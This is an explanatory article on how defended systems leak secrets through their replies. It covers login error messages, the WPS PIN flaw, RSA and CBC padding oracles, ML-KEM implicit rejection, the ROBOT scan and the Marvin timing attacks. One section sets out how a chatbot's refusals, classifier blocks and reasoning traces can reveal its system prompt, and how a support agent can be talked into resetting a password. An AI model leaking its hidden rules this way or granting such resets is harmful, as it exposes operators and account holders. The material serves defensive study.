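# When attackers query the defended system for help defeating its defenses

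## How a defended system can help its attacker by answering

Most computer systems that guard something also have to answer the public. A bank's website shows strangers whether the password they typed worked. A mail server returns messages it cannot accept, often with a reason. A company's help desk takes calls from people who have lost access to their accounts, and a chatbot replies to almost anything. An attacker can use these services just as a customer does, and may learn something about what the system protects, or get the system to hand it over, without breaking the protection itself. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades and can often calculate how much a careless reply helps an attacker. The problem is newer for AI systems, whose replies are much longer than a server's and can explain the system's own rules.

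### Three kinds of help

At a minimum, a system gives a verdict of accepted or rejected. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a nonprofit foundation's guide for web developers, recommends that login pages show one generic message, such as "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password", whether the password was wrong, the account does not exist or the account is locked. No login page can hide the verdict itself, because people know when they have failed to get in.

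A refusal helps an attacker more when it includes a reason or hint. If a login page displays "unknown username" for a wrong name and "incorrect password" for a wrong password, a stranger can try names until the second message appears. The stranger then has a valid username, which is half of what a login requires. The example is from MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, which defines the weakness as different responses that reveal a system's internal state to someone with no right to it. MITRE adds that the difference can be a bug or a deliberate choice. A designer might choose it to help customers who mistype their usernames.

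A system can give an attacker hints even when its error messages are identical. Some login pages look up the username first and run the slower password check only if the name exists. An unknown username and a wrong password then produce the same message, but the reply for the unknown username comes back sooner. OWASP warns that an attacker can measure this difference to learn which usernames exist. The numeric status code that a web server sends with each page can also differ when the text is the same. The remedy is to give the same reply, in the same time, whatever the reason a request failed.

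A system can also help an attacker by taking an action. Suppose an attacker calls the help desk, claims to be an employee who has lost her phone, and gets the agent to reset the employee's password. The attacker no longer needs the old password. The agent may be a person or, as with Meta's support assistant, an AI system. In either case, security depends on the authorization check, the step that decides whether this person is allowed to have this done, and not on the conversation around it. An ordinary password-recovery page has a decent check because it sends the reset link to the email address already on the account, so a stranger who requests a reset gets nothing without access to the mailbox. On the telephone, the only check may be whether the agent finds the caller convincing.

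### A lock with four digits

Arithmetic shows how much a hint can be worth. A four-digit lock has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible codes. If a wrong code produces only a red light, each failed try rules out a single code, so an attacker may need all 10,000 tries and will need about 5,000 on average. Now add a small lamp over each digit that lights up when that digit is right. The attacker turns the first wheel until its lamp comes on, which takes at most ten tries, leaves it there, and goes on to the second. Four wheels take at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 tries. (Someone who sets all four wheels to the same digit each time, and watches all four lamps, needs only ten.)

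With the lamps, the tries needed for each digit add instead of multiplying. A plain lock with *n* digits can take up to 10ⁿ tries to open, while one with lamps takes at most 10*n*. Adding digits is the usual way to strengthen a lock, but it does almost nothing for the lock with lamps. An eight-digit code takes up to 100 million tries on the plain lock and at most 80 on the lock with lamps.

Cryptographers call a system an oracle when it answers questions chosen by an attacker and so reveals something about a secret it holds or a rule it applies. Each answer can be very small, as in padding attacks, where a server reveals only whether a decrypted message had the right format. Adaptive querying means choosing each question based on earlier answers. This helps when one answer determines which question is worth asking next. It doesn't help against the plain lock, because a red light gives no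 reason to prefer one remaining code over another, and the attacker could write out all the guesses in advance.

Millions of home routers once helped attackers guess their PINs. Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) is an industry standard that lets a device join a wireless network using the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum computed from the other seven, so an attacker guessing whole PINs would need up to 10 million tries. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), however, the message a router sent after a failed attempt let an attacker determine whether the first half of the PIN was correct. The attacker therefore needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the three unknown digits of the second, or 11,000 in all, a reduction by a factor of about 900.

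CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, estimated that the attack takes 4 to 10 hours with freely available tools. At the same pace, ten million tries would take between five months and a little over a year, which would have deterred most people trying to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi.

The number of queries a system allows matters, as does what each answer reveals. Many routers reportedly had no limit on failed attempts. Technicolor, one of the manufacturers, told the CERT Coordination Center that its products locked for five minutes after five retries, and that in its own test an attacker needed about 189 hours, or nearly eight days, to try every possible PIN. If the router had revealed only whether the whole PIN was correct, the same lock would have extended the attack to nearly twenty years. For websites, OWASP advises counting failures per account, so that an attacker cannot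 avoid the limit by switching to another internet address, but warns that anyone can use such a rule to lock out the real owner.

### Why systems answer at all

Some systems should make every failure silent and uninformative, but most people who trigger an error are not attackers. Web accessibility rules even require hints. *Understanding SC 3.3.3 Error Suggestion (Level AA)*, published by the web standards body W3C, explains one such rule: if a page detects an input error and a correction is known, the page must suggest it. If a form requires the name of a month and the user types "12", the page might ask whether the user meant December. W3C notes that people with learning disabilities may be unable to complete a form without such help, and that every extra attempt takes effort for people with motor impairments.

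Operators also need to know why requests fail so that they can find faults. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal) defines a standard format for one program to tell another why a request failed. In its example, a shop's server refuses a purchase and reports that the balance is 30 while the item costs 50, so that the customer's software can top up the account. The reply can also carry an identifier for the failure, which support staff or investigators can look up later. Help desks have to respond to failures too. Turning away every caller who cannot prove their identity in the normal way would make a help desk secure, but it could then never help people who have lost their passwords.

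All of these documents address the danger. The accessibility rule has an exception for cases where a suggestion would jeopardize security, and Nottingham and colleagues tell developers to vet every detail they put in an error message. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US standards institute, error messages should let people correct the problem "without revealing information that could be exploited", and only designated people or roles should see them.

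That last requirement is the more practical one, because it lets engineers see the full details in a log while the person at the keyboard sees only a short message. The log then needs protecting too, since it can contain secrets. NIST gives the example of a user who types a password into the username box, which puts the password in the record of failed logins. Separating the two audiences doesn't work where honest users and attackers arrive by the same route, as they do at a login page, which exists to tell them apart. OWASP acknowledges that a generic message may confuse legitimate users, some of whom will give up, so it lets each team decide according to how critical the application is. MITRE likewise recommends a balance between cryptic and overly detailed messages, but neither organization offers a way to calculate where that balance lies.

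### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Cryptographers have long held that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, and the second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

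One practical argument for the principle is that the owner of a lock can change its code in a minute, while the manufacturer cannot easily change a design installed in a million houses. Petitcolas concludes more broadly that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. The principle requires a system to remain secure even if its design is published, but it does not oblige anyone to publish the design.

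The lock with lamps passes this test. Its maker could publish the blueprints without revealing any digit of anyone's code. An attacker can still open it in 40 tries, because the lock reveals its code piece by piece as it is used. Kerckhoffs's principle covers what an attacker can safely know before the first query, but not what the answers add. If anything, the principle makes leaks through answers a more pressing problem, because an attacker who knows the design knows what every lamp means. A designer who accepts the principle therefore has to assume that the attacker will correctly interpret any signal the system gives off, including unintended ones.

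### What a deployed language model can give away

Several parts of a commercial chatbot can leak. One is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer writes and the language model receives before the customer's first message. In a shop's customer chat, the system prompt might set the tone, list the products and require a manager's approval for refunds above 50 dollars. Customers do not normally see this text, but the model receives it as input for every reply and can repeat or paraphrase it.

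When a customer asks for something that the model's training or instructions rule out, the model usually refuses, with or without giving a reason. "I can't help with that" is close to a bare verdict. A refusal that mentions the 50-dollar limit is a hint, which an honest customer would welcome. Many developers also add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies and can block them. A block is also a verdict, and if it looks different from the model's own refusals, it reveals which defense was triggered, much as the two login messages revealed which half of the login had failed.

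Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. Developers may show users the trace, show them a summary or hide it. If the shop's customers can read the trace, they may find the refund rule there even when the final reply leaves it out. If the model can issue refunds itself through the shop's payment system, the third kind of help also becomes possible. It then matters whether separate software authorizes the refund or the model decides during the chat.

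Unlike a lock's lamp, which is always right and gives the same answer each time, a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its self-report, meaning what it says about its own rules, limits or behavior, may also be wrong. That makes it a noisier oracle, but its replies can run to hundreds of words, so they can reveal far more secret information than a lamp can. Researchers have to measure which of these differences matters more.

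### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from proofs, scans, incident reports and experiments. A proof covers every attacker who fits its assumptions, including those with methods nobody has thought of yet, but it applies to a mathematical model, and a real server may give off a signal that the model omits, such as the time it takes to reply. In a scan, researchers send test requests to large numbers of live servers and count how many give distinguishable replies. This shows how common a flaw is, but not whether anyone has exploited it. Incident reports show that attackers used a weakness, and sometimes how much damage resulted. They are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, since victims choose what to disclose and hardly anyone writes up the calls that a help desk handled properly. Experiments on language models come closest to identifying causes, because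 a researcher can change one thing, such as whether the model gives a reason when it refuses, and hold the rest fixed. Their results are specific to the models tested, which developers tend to replace within months.

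## Cryptographic theory: what a yes-or-no answer gives away

The lamps on the imaginary lock are an obvious weakness because each one gives information about a single digit. Cryptographers found the same weakness in systems that give a much less obvious hint. For example, a server may decrypt any message it receives and reveal only whether the result has the right format. From enough of these replies, an attacker can work out the contents of someone else's message.

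### Padding and the check on it

RSA is a public-key system, so anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. It works on one large number at a time, which is 128 bytes long with a 1,024-bit key. The data is usually much shorter. In the late 1990s, for example, a browser opening a secure connection sent the server a secret of only 48 bytes. Software fills the rest of the space with padding, extra bytes that carry no message.

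The PKCS #1 standard set the format. A block begins with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes. Then a zero byte marks the end of the padding, and the data comes last. The random bytes make two encryptions of the same data look different. The receiver decrypts the block, checks that it fits this format and removes the padding.

If the block's padding is invalid, a server will naturally return an error. The error looks harmless because it contains no part of the message, and honest senders rarely trigger it, since their software always pads correctly.

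### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*, showed that this error is enough to decrypt an intercepted message. The attack works because someone who holds an RSA-encrypted number can multiply the hidden number by any factor without decrypting it. She encrypts the factor with the public key, multiplies the two encrypted values together, and sends the product to the server to see whether it passes the format check.

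A toy version shows why the reply helps. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 999 and then wrap around, as on a clock, and the server accepts a number if it is between 200 and 299. The attacker has intercepted an encrypted number from an honest sender, so she knows it is one of those hundred. She asks the server to check the number multiplied by 11. The product is between 2,200 and 3,289, and the server accepts it only if its last three digits are between 200 and 299. A yes therefore means the original number is between 200 and 209 or between 291 and 299. That answer reduces a hundred candidates to 19, and she can narrow them further by repeating the query with other multipliers.

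The real attack has the same structure with larger numbers. Write *n* for the number at which RSA's arithmetic starts again, *k* for its length in bytes, *m* for the hidden message and *s* for the attacker's factor, and let *B* = 2^(8(*k*−2)). A block that begins with the bytes 0 and 2 is a number between 2*B* and 3*B*, so a yes tells the attacker that

2*B* ≤ (*m* × *s* mod *n*) < 3*B*.

Each yes rules out most of the possible values of *m*. Once a single range is left, the attacker can choose factors that are much more likely to pass. Each further yes then cuts the range roughly in half until one number remains.

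Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack takes about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. Nearly all of them come at the start. By his figures, a randomly chosen block passes the check only about once in 364,000 tries, so a yes gives the attacker a lot of information, while a no gives almost none. The attacker needs about three yeses before the faster halving can begin, and the thousand or so halvings that follow take only about 11,000 queries altogether.

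The estimate is heuristic because Bleichenbacher had to assume that the outcomes for different factors are independent. He therefore also tested the attack on an oracle he had built himself, with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, and it needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The number of queries also depends on details that seem unrelated to security, such as the exact key length. Key lengths are usually a multiple of eight bits. With a key one bit longer than such a multiple, a random block passes far more often, and about 8,000 queries would be enough.

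Later researchers made the attack much cheaper. Focardi (2012), in *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, working with Steel, Bardou and three others, measured the original algorithm and two improved attacks on messages encrypted under a 1,024-bit key:

| Attack | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher's original algorithm | 215,000 | 163,000 |
| Improved algorithm | 49,000 | 14,500 |
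| Improved attack on certain devices | 9,400 | 3,800 |

Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, summarizes the progress as a fall from about one million queries to "as few as 3800", but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The original algorithm already needed far fewer than a million queries in these tests, partly because an attacker who starts from a genuine message can skip one of the three long searches. The 3,800 figure is a median, and it applies only to devices whose implementation details made the attack easier. The improved algorithm still needs only about one-eleventh as many queries as the original by the median, and the team found vulnerable security tokens, smartcards and the Estonian electronic identity card.

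An attacker can learn whether the padding is correct without an explicit error message about it. Bleichenbacher described a receiver that also checks the sender's digital signature, which the attacker cannot forge. If the receiver sends one error for bad padding and another for a bad signature, the second error confirms that the padding was correct. If the two errors are identical but the receiver checks the signature only after accepting the padding, a slower rejection confirms it too. Strong authentication later in the connection does not prevent this, because the attacker already has her answer by then and can disconnect.

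SSL, the predecessor of today's TLS that protected web connections at the time, had this weakness. Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher, and only one checked everything and revealed nothing through its error alerts. Bleichenbacher pointed out that a server could make the attack impractical by also checking the protocol's version number inside the block and sending the same alert for every kind of mismatch. A random block would then pass about once in a trillion tries, but he still declined to call such a protocol secure.

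### Vaudenay's attack on block ciphers

RSA is slow, so most systems use it only to agree on a shared key, then encrypt the traffic under that key with a block cipher, which scrambles 8 or 16 bytes at a time. Messages seldom fill a whole number of blocks, so they need padding too. A common rule is to add *n* bytes that each have the value *n*. For example, a five-byte message in an eight-byte block gets three bytes of value 3. After decrypting a message, the receiver checks that the last bytes follow the rule.

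Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that this check can leak the whole message. The flaw appears when the cipher runs in CBC mode, which links each block to the one before it. Changing a bit in one encrypted block changes the same bit in the next block after decryption, so an attacker can alter a block in a controlled way without being able to read it. Whether the altered block ends in valid padding depends on its original last byte, so the receiver's yes or no confirms or rules out a guess about that byte. Once the attacker knows the last byte, she can find the one before it in the same way, and so on through the block.

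A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs 128 queries per byte on average. As with the lock with lamps, the tries add instead of multiplying, so an 8-byte block takes an average of 1,024 queries and a 16-byte block takes 2,048. At ten queries a second, the attack through the padding check recovers the 16-byte block in less than four minutes. Guessing all 16 bytes at once would take 2¹²⁷ tries on average, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is more than 10²¹ years at a billion guesses a second.

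The padding rule determines whether the attacker can recover a block piece by piece or has to guess it whole. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, compared eight rules. Under one that many standards recommend, the sender adds a single 1 bit and then as many 0 bits as the block needs. The only invalid block under this rule is all zeros. To provoke an error, the attacker has to guess the entire block correctly, which brings her back to 2¹²⁷ tries for 16 bytes. Black and Urtubia still did not consider the rule safe, because letters open with standard greetings and files with standard headers, and an attacker with a short list of candidates can use the server to find out which one is right. Only rules that treat every possible block as valid removed the oracle.

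How a system reacts after an error also matters. TLS treated a padding error as fatal and closed the session, so an attacker had only one guess at the last byte, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right, before losing the oracle. Vaudenay called this a bomb oracle. The version of TLS for mobile phones was an almost perfect oracle because it sent padding warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open, since setting up a new one took a lot of a phone's resources. The internet security protocol IPsec discarded the bad message without replying and logged the error, but Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still learn something from the silence.

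### Repairs that failed

Vaudenay examined several changes to the encryption meant to stop an attacker from altering blocks predictably, and found that most of them did not work. Encrypting two or three times in CBC mode was still vulnerable to a similar attack. A newer mode called HCBC had a mathematical proof of security, yet the padding oracle did more damage there than in plain CBC, because it revealed part of the secret key. The proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who can obtain encryptions of messages they choose, not those who can also send altered messages to a server that reveals whether the padding is valid.

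CBC mode's security proof has the same gap. After Vaudenay's result, a draft of an international standard recommended keeping the starting value (IV) of each encryption secret and random, which blocked most of the known attacks. Yau, Paterson and Mitchell, in *Padding Oracle Attacks on CBC-mode Encryption with Secret and Random IVs*, found new attacks that still worked with several padding rules. In one of their examples, an attacker who has collected seven other encrypted messages of suitable lengths recovers 56 of the 64 bits in a block with about 900 queries. They note that these attacks don't contradict the proof, because its model leaves out the information a padding oracle supplies.

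### Granting the attacker the oracle

Cryptographers already had a definition that covers such attackers, called chosen-ciphertext security. It takes the form of a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The defender flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge. The attacker must say which message it contains. Before answering, she may send the defender any encrypted messages except the challenge itself, including altered copies of it, and the defender decrypts them for her in full.

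An attacker who guesses at random will be right half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better she does. If *b* is the result of the coin flip and *b*′ is the attacker's guess, both written as 0 or 1, her advantage is

Pr(*b*′ = 1 when *b* = 1) − Pr(*b*′ = 1 when *b* = 0).

Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing correctly gives 1. A scheme counts as secure if the advantage stays tiny for every attacker with realistic computing power. In the weaker chosen-plaintext version of the game, the attacker can request encryptions but not decryptions.

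The definition lets the attacker see full decryptions, which no sensible server would send to strangers. This generosity is useful because a designer cannot foresee whether a future server will leak a message's format, first byte or length. If a scheme is safe even when the attacker sees full decryptions, it is also safe when the attacker sees any reply the server could have computed from the decrypted text. Bleichenbacher wrote that people often regarded a failure in this game as only a theoretical weakness, and his attack ended that view.

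Bleichenbacher recommended a padding method for RSA called OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had designed to meet this standard, and version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted it. In 2001 James Manger found an attack on it. As Black and Urtubia explain, OAEP software first decrypts a message and then checks its integrity, and Manger's attack needs a server that reveals when something went wrong between those two steps. According to Kario, the attack can succeed with about one query per bit of the key, or roughly a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. That is far fewer queries than the attack on the old padding needed, and the old padding had no security proof. The proof for OAEP treats decryption as a single step that either returns the message or fails, so it did not apply to the programs that failed in two distinguishable ways.

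### Authenticating before decrypting

Both attacks require the receiver to process messages that the attacker has altered, which authentication can prevent. The sender uses a second secret key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), and attaches it to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce the right tag for a new message.

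Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, considered schemes in which nobody without the key can produce a new encrypted message that the receiver will accept. They called this property integrity of ciphertexts and showed that, combined with chosen-plaintext security, it guarantees chosen-ciphertext security. The attacker knows in advance that the receiver will reject anything new she sends, so the replies tell her nothing.

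The main internet protocols each encrypted the message and computed the tag in a different order. IPsec encrypted the message first and computed the tag over the encrypted result. SSL computed the tag first and encrypted message and tag together. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, encrypted the message and sent it with a tag computed over the unencrypted text. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, proved that only IPsec's order is safe with every combination of a secure cipher and a secure MAC. With that order, the receiver can check the tag before decrypting anything, so an altered message never reaches the padding check.

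To show that the other two orders can fail, Krawczyk constructed a cipher that keeps messages perfectly secret from an eavesdropper. When this cipher is used in SSL's order, with any MAC, an attacker can recover passwords by altering messages in transit and watching whether the receiver accepts them. Some altered messages still decrypt to the original text and others do not, depending on the secret, so acceptance alone reveals information about it. Uniform failure, in which the receiver gives the same reply in the same time whatever the reason for rejection, would not prevent this attack.

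Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is safe with CBC mode and with another common type of cipher, which were the ones in use. He warned that the result was fragile, because seemingly innocent changes to the encryption could break it. In 2002 Vaudenay noted that the proof assumed attackers had no side channel, and he left open whether the result would hold if they had one. It failed in practice in 2003, when Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered messages protected in CBC mode by OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of SSL, by telling padding failures from MAC failures.

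Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton observe in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* that many caveats have emerged to the conventional wisdom that encrypting first and authenticating second is the only order that always works. That order is still preferable because the attacker learns from a failed tag only that she altered the message, which she already knew.

### When errors can be told apart

By 2013, a decade of such attacks had raised the question of how attackers could break SSL just by submitting messages for decryption, when SSL had a proof of chosen-ciphertext security. *On Symmetric Encryption with Distinguishable Decryption Failures*, by Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues, traced the conflict to the standard model's use of a single symbol, ⊥, for every decryption failure. Real software can fail in several ways, and outsiders can often tell them apart. The paper therefore replaced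 ⊥ with a list of symbols, ⊥₁, ⊥₂ and so on, which can stand for different error messages or for the same message arriving at different times.

Under this more realistic model, the theorem of Bellare and Namprempre is no longer true. The original proof relies on predicting the server's reply to an altered message. When the server can return several different errors, the attacker knows that the message will fail but not which error she will see. Boldyreva and colleagues showed the problem with a deliberately bad scheme. It rejects every forged message, but returns one error if the first bit of the decrypted text is 0 and another if it is 1. An attacker who damages only the tag of an intercepted message gets an error that reveals the message's first bit. She wins the chosen-ciphertext game almost every time, even though the scheme has both chosen-plaintext security and integrity of ciphertexts.

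They repaired the theorem by strengthening its conditions. The scheme must keep messages secret from an attacker who can submit anything and see exactly which error comes back, and it must also prevent that attacker from forging messages. They showed that the second condition is necessary by constructing a scheme whose error messages reveal a valid encrypted message one bit at a time. An attacker who can tell the errors apart can reconstruct that message and submit it, though forgery remains impossible for anyone who sees only whether a message was accepted or rejected.

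Boldyreva and colleagues also define uniform failure precisely, calling a scheme error-invariant if no efficient attacker can make it produce more than one of its possible errors. They prove that error invariance is not enough to protect a scheme that is otherwise secure only against chosen-plaintext attacks. Their example adds a block of zeros to the end of each message before encrypting it, and the receiver accepts a message if it ends in zeros. The scheme has only one error, but an attacker can cut off the final block and see whether the receiver accepts the shortened message, which reveals whether the block before it was also all zeros. Identical errors hide the reason for a rejection, but an attacker can still learn about the message from whether it was rejected.

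Their last result is the most useful for designers. If the sender pads, then encrypts, then computes the tag over the encrypted message, the scheme is chosen-ciphertext secure with any padding rule and any cipher that resists chosen-plaintext attacks, even if the cipher's errors are distinguishable. The MAC that produces the tag must be slightly stronger than usual, so that an attacker cannot find even a second valid tag for a message she has already seen. The alternative is to keep SSL's order and make all failures look alike, which the designers of TLS required from version 1.1 onward. Boldyreva and colleagues consider it dangerous to assume that failures will look alike, given how often programmers have failed to achieve this.

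### Implicit rejection in ML-KEM

A tag requires a key that both sides already share, so it can't protect the first contact between strangers, which is where RSA was vulnerable. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) handles that case by removing the error. It specifies ML-KEM, which gives two parties a shared 256-bit key and replaces methods such as RSA that a large quantum computer could break. Alice publishes one key and keeps another private. Bob uses the public key to generate the shared key and an encrypted message, and Alice uses her private key to compute the same shared key from that message.

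Alice's software decrypts Bob's message to a short random value, which determines everything else an honest Bob would have done, including the random choices in his encryption. The software can therefore check the message by repeating the encryption and comparing the result with what arrived, rather than by looking for a format. If the two match, it outputs the shared key. If they differ in even a single bit, it outputs a different 256-bit value, computed by hashing the received message with a secret random number stored with Alice's private key. NIST calls this implicit rejection.

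The substitute looks as random as a real key to anyone without that secret number. The same bad message also always produces the same substitute. If the software chose a new random value each time, an attacker could send one message twice and recognize a rejection because the results differed. The connection will still fail later, because the two sides hold different keys, but the attacker learns nothing new from that failure, because any message she made by altering someone else's will fail the comparison, whatever the original contained.

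The method rarely causes problems for honest users. With correct inputs and no interference, Alice and Bob end up with different keys with a probability of about 2⁻¹³⁹ in the smallest version of ML-KEM and less in the larger ones. ML-KEM still fails openly when a message has the wrong length. The software must refuse such a message before processing it, which is safe because the sender already knows the length.

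A small coding mistake could bring the oracle back. While NIST was preparing the standard, Renes (2023), in *ML-KEM Decaps return code handling*, pointed out that the software could return its random-looking key along with a status code showing whether the key was right, which would add an explicit rejection to the implicit one. He added that some return codes are practically unavoidable, because hardware fails and attackers deliberately induce faults. In the final standard, NIST classes the result of the comparison as secret. The software must destroy it before finishing and may not output it in any form.

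The security proof for ML-KEM assumes that it is hard to solve certain systems of linear equations that contain small errors, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It also treats hash functions as perfectly random, which is why NIST describes the setting as a "heuristic model". The proof is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as the keys grow, so the strength of the three versions in use is estimated from the best known attacks. Within those limits, the proof covers every efficient attacker who can submit messages and see the resulting keys.

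It doesn't cover the time a computer takes, the power it draws or the programmer's mistakes. NIST states that software can conform to the standard and still be insecure. Developers may replace the published steps with any others that give the same output for the same input, so two conforming programs can take different amounts of time. Evaluators therefore treat provable security, resistance to known attacks and the side channels of implementations as separate subjects, as Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) do in *CRYPTREC*, an assessment of ML-KEM for a Japanese government program. The substitute key also needs protection. Robinson, in *Updates for FIPS 203*, reported that engineers at the chipmaker NXP had asked NIST to swap the order of two inputs to the hash to make the key easier to shield, but NIST kept the original order.

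Programmers have also added implicit rejection to the old RSA padding, and the results show how much of the security a proof can leave to their implementation. In his work on the Marvin attack, Kario measured the effect of Mozilla's adding it to the cryptographic library that Firefox uses. The difference in response time between well-formed and badly formed messages fell from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. He attributes the remaining difference to the library's general-purpose arithmetic, which drops leading zeros from large numbers and so takes slightly less time when a decrypted number is small.

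## Scans of live servers: error messages and other signs of why a request failed

TLS has included a defense against Bleichenbacher's attack since 1999, the year after he published it. In 2017 Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested whether the defense worked in practice by sending badly formatted messages to the web's most popular sites. They reported in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018) that nearly 28,000 of the top million sites still revealed whether a message's padding was correct.

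### How the ROBOT scan worked

When a message has bad padding, the TLS standard requires the server to continue with a random number in place of the secret it could not extract. The connection fails one step later, with the same alert (a short coded error message) that any wrong secret would cause. Good and bad padding should therefore look the same from outside.

To check this, Böck and colleagues sent each server five messages, one correct and four with different flaws. A server passed only if it responded to all five in the same way. They repeated the test on the servers that passed, this time leaving the connection unfinished, because some servers responded differently only then. They also retested every server that failed before counting it, since a slow network can cause the same silence as a faulty server.

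The team compared the alerts, but also recorded how many arrived and what happened to the connection. Some products still sent different alerts for different errors, as servers had in 1998. With others, the difference was in the number of alerts or in how the connection ended:

| Product | Response to a valid message | Response to an invalid message |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ACE | An alert | A different alert |
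| F5, one configuration | One alert | The same alert twice |
| F5, another configuration | Silence until the connection timed out | An alert |
| Citrix NetScaler, with one type of cipher | Connection reset | Silence until the connection timed out |
| Cisco ASA | Silence until the connection timed out | Connection reset |

The attack works if an outsider can tell two cases apart, and either one can produce the error. Waiting for a timeout slows an attacker down, and Böck and colleagues thought an attack on the Citrix devices would probably require many connections at once.

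Facebook's first repair missed one of these signals. *The ROBOT Attack* had used the flaw to sign the message "We hacked Facebook with a Bleichenbacher Oracle (JS/HB)" with facebook.com's private key, without learning the key. Facebook patched its servers within a week. The researchers then found that if they left the connection unfinished, the servers waited for the rest after a correctly padded message but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook fixed that within a week too. The fault was in the company's own modification of OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software.

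### How many sites were vulnerable

The best estimate comes from two scans in November 2017 of the million most visited domains, as ranked by the traffic-measuring company Alexa. Of these, 27,965 (2.8 percent) were vulnerable, including 27 of the top 100 ("almost a third" in the paper's abstract). Böck and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to OpenSSL, which handled bad padding correctly. They attribute the high rate among large sites to the popularity of F5's devices, which handle encrypted connections for the web servers behind them. About 21,000 of the vulnerable hosts behaved like F5 products.

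The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the figure for the top 100 includes hosts found in earlier scans that their owners had already repaired. Böck and colleagues call all their numbers rough estimates. The November scans missed servers that were vulnerable only with certain ciphers, and they probably flagged some that were erratic rather than vulnerable. They also counted weak oracles, which confirm a message only if its format is correct in nearly every detail. Exploiting a weak oracle takes several million queries, compared with less than a million for a strong one.

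A site could also be at risk without being vulnerable itself. WhatsApp's main web page passed the test, but several other WhatsApp servers failed, and their certificate was also valid for the main page. The researchers believed that a fast enough attacker could have used those servers to impersonate the main page.

### Why a 19-year-old flaw survived

After 1998 the designers of TLS kept the old padding instead of replacing it, so that existing software would still work, and added instructions for hiding padding errors. The first instructions did not cover messages with correct padding but the wrong protocol version number inside. In 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa showed that servers could leak information when handling such messages. The designers added more instructions, and by TLS 1.2 the standard offered two alternative procedures, each with variations, but recommended only one of the two.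 Böck and colleagues were not surprised that programmers made mistakes implementing these instructions.

Most of the popular tools for testing TLS servers did not check for Bleichenbacher's flaw, and several vendors had evidently never tested their own products for it, despite warnings published in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The researchers stressed that the project had taken little work, since they had made only minor changes to a famous attack.

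They concluded that workarounds were the wrong strategy and advised operators to turn off RSA encryption entirely. Browsers already had a better way to agree on keys, and the internet company Cloudflare told the team that only about 1 percent of connections to its servers still used RSA encryption. On a mail server run by one of the researchers, the people who still depended on it were using the mail app that came with old Android phones. Cisco's ACE devices supported no other method, so their owners could not turn it off. Cisco had stopped selling the devices in 2013 and declined to fix them, although the scan suggested that cisco.com was still running on them.

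The next version of TLS, published in 2018, dropped RSA encryption. That did not protect servers that continued to accept older versions.

### Timing differences in software libraries

The ROBOT scan did not measure servers' reply times, because random delays on the internet make small differences hard to detect. A server could therefore pass the scan and still leak information through timing. In his 2023 work on the Marvin attack, Kario looked for such leaks in the laboratory. He tested five cryptographic libraries, which other programs use for encryption, and found leaks in all of them.

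OpenSSL was among them. It took about 381 microseconds to reply, and its reply times for the kinds of message Kario compared differed by just under 30 nanoseconds. He could detect the difference after about 10,000 measurements of each kind, on a computer he had carefully adjusted to run at a constant speed. OpenSSL's developers released a fix in February 2023, and he then found no difference larger than 10 nanoseconds. The 2.8 percent in the ROBOT study is therefore only the share of sites whose replies visibly differed, and many of the sites that passed were using software with a timing leak.

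Kario also used timing differences to decrypt messages, which is harder than detecting the differences. He did this with two libraries that give Python programs access to OpenSSL. When OpenSSL reported bad padding, the libraries raised a Python error, which changed how long the call took. Using one library on an ordinary laptop, he decrypted a message in about nine hours with 163,000 queries. The other took slightly under four hours. He timed the libraries directly in these attacks. He also detected leaks over an ordinary local network, but he did not scan live servers, so his results do not show how many sites an attacker could have exploited over the internet.

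### ASP.NET's error codes

Ordinary web error messages can also act as a padding oracle. In September 2010, the researchers Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo revealed this flaw in ASP.NET, Microsoft's framework for building websites. Their paper, *Cryptography in the Web*, cites an estimate that a quarter of all websites used ASP.NET.

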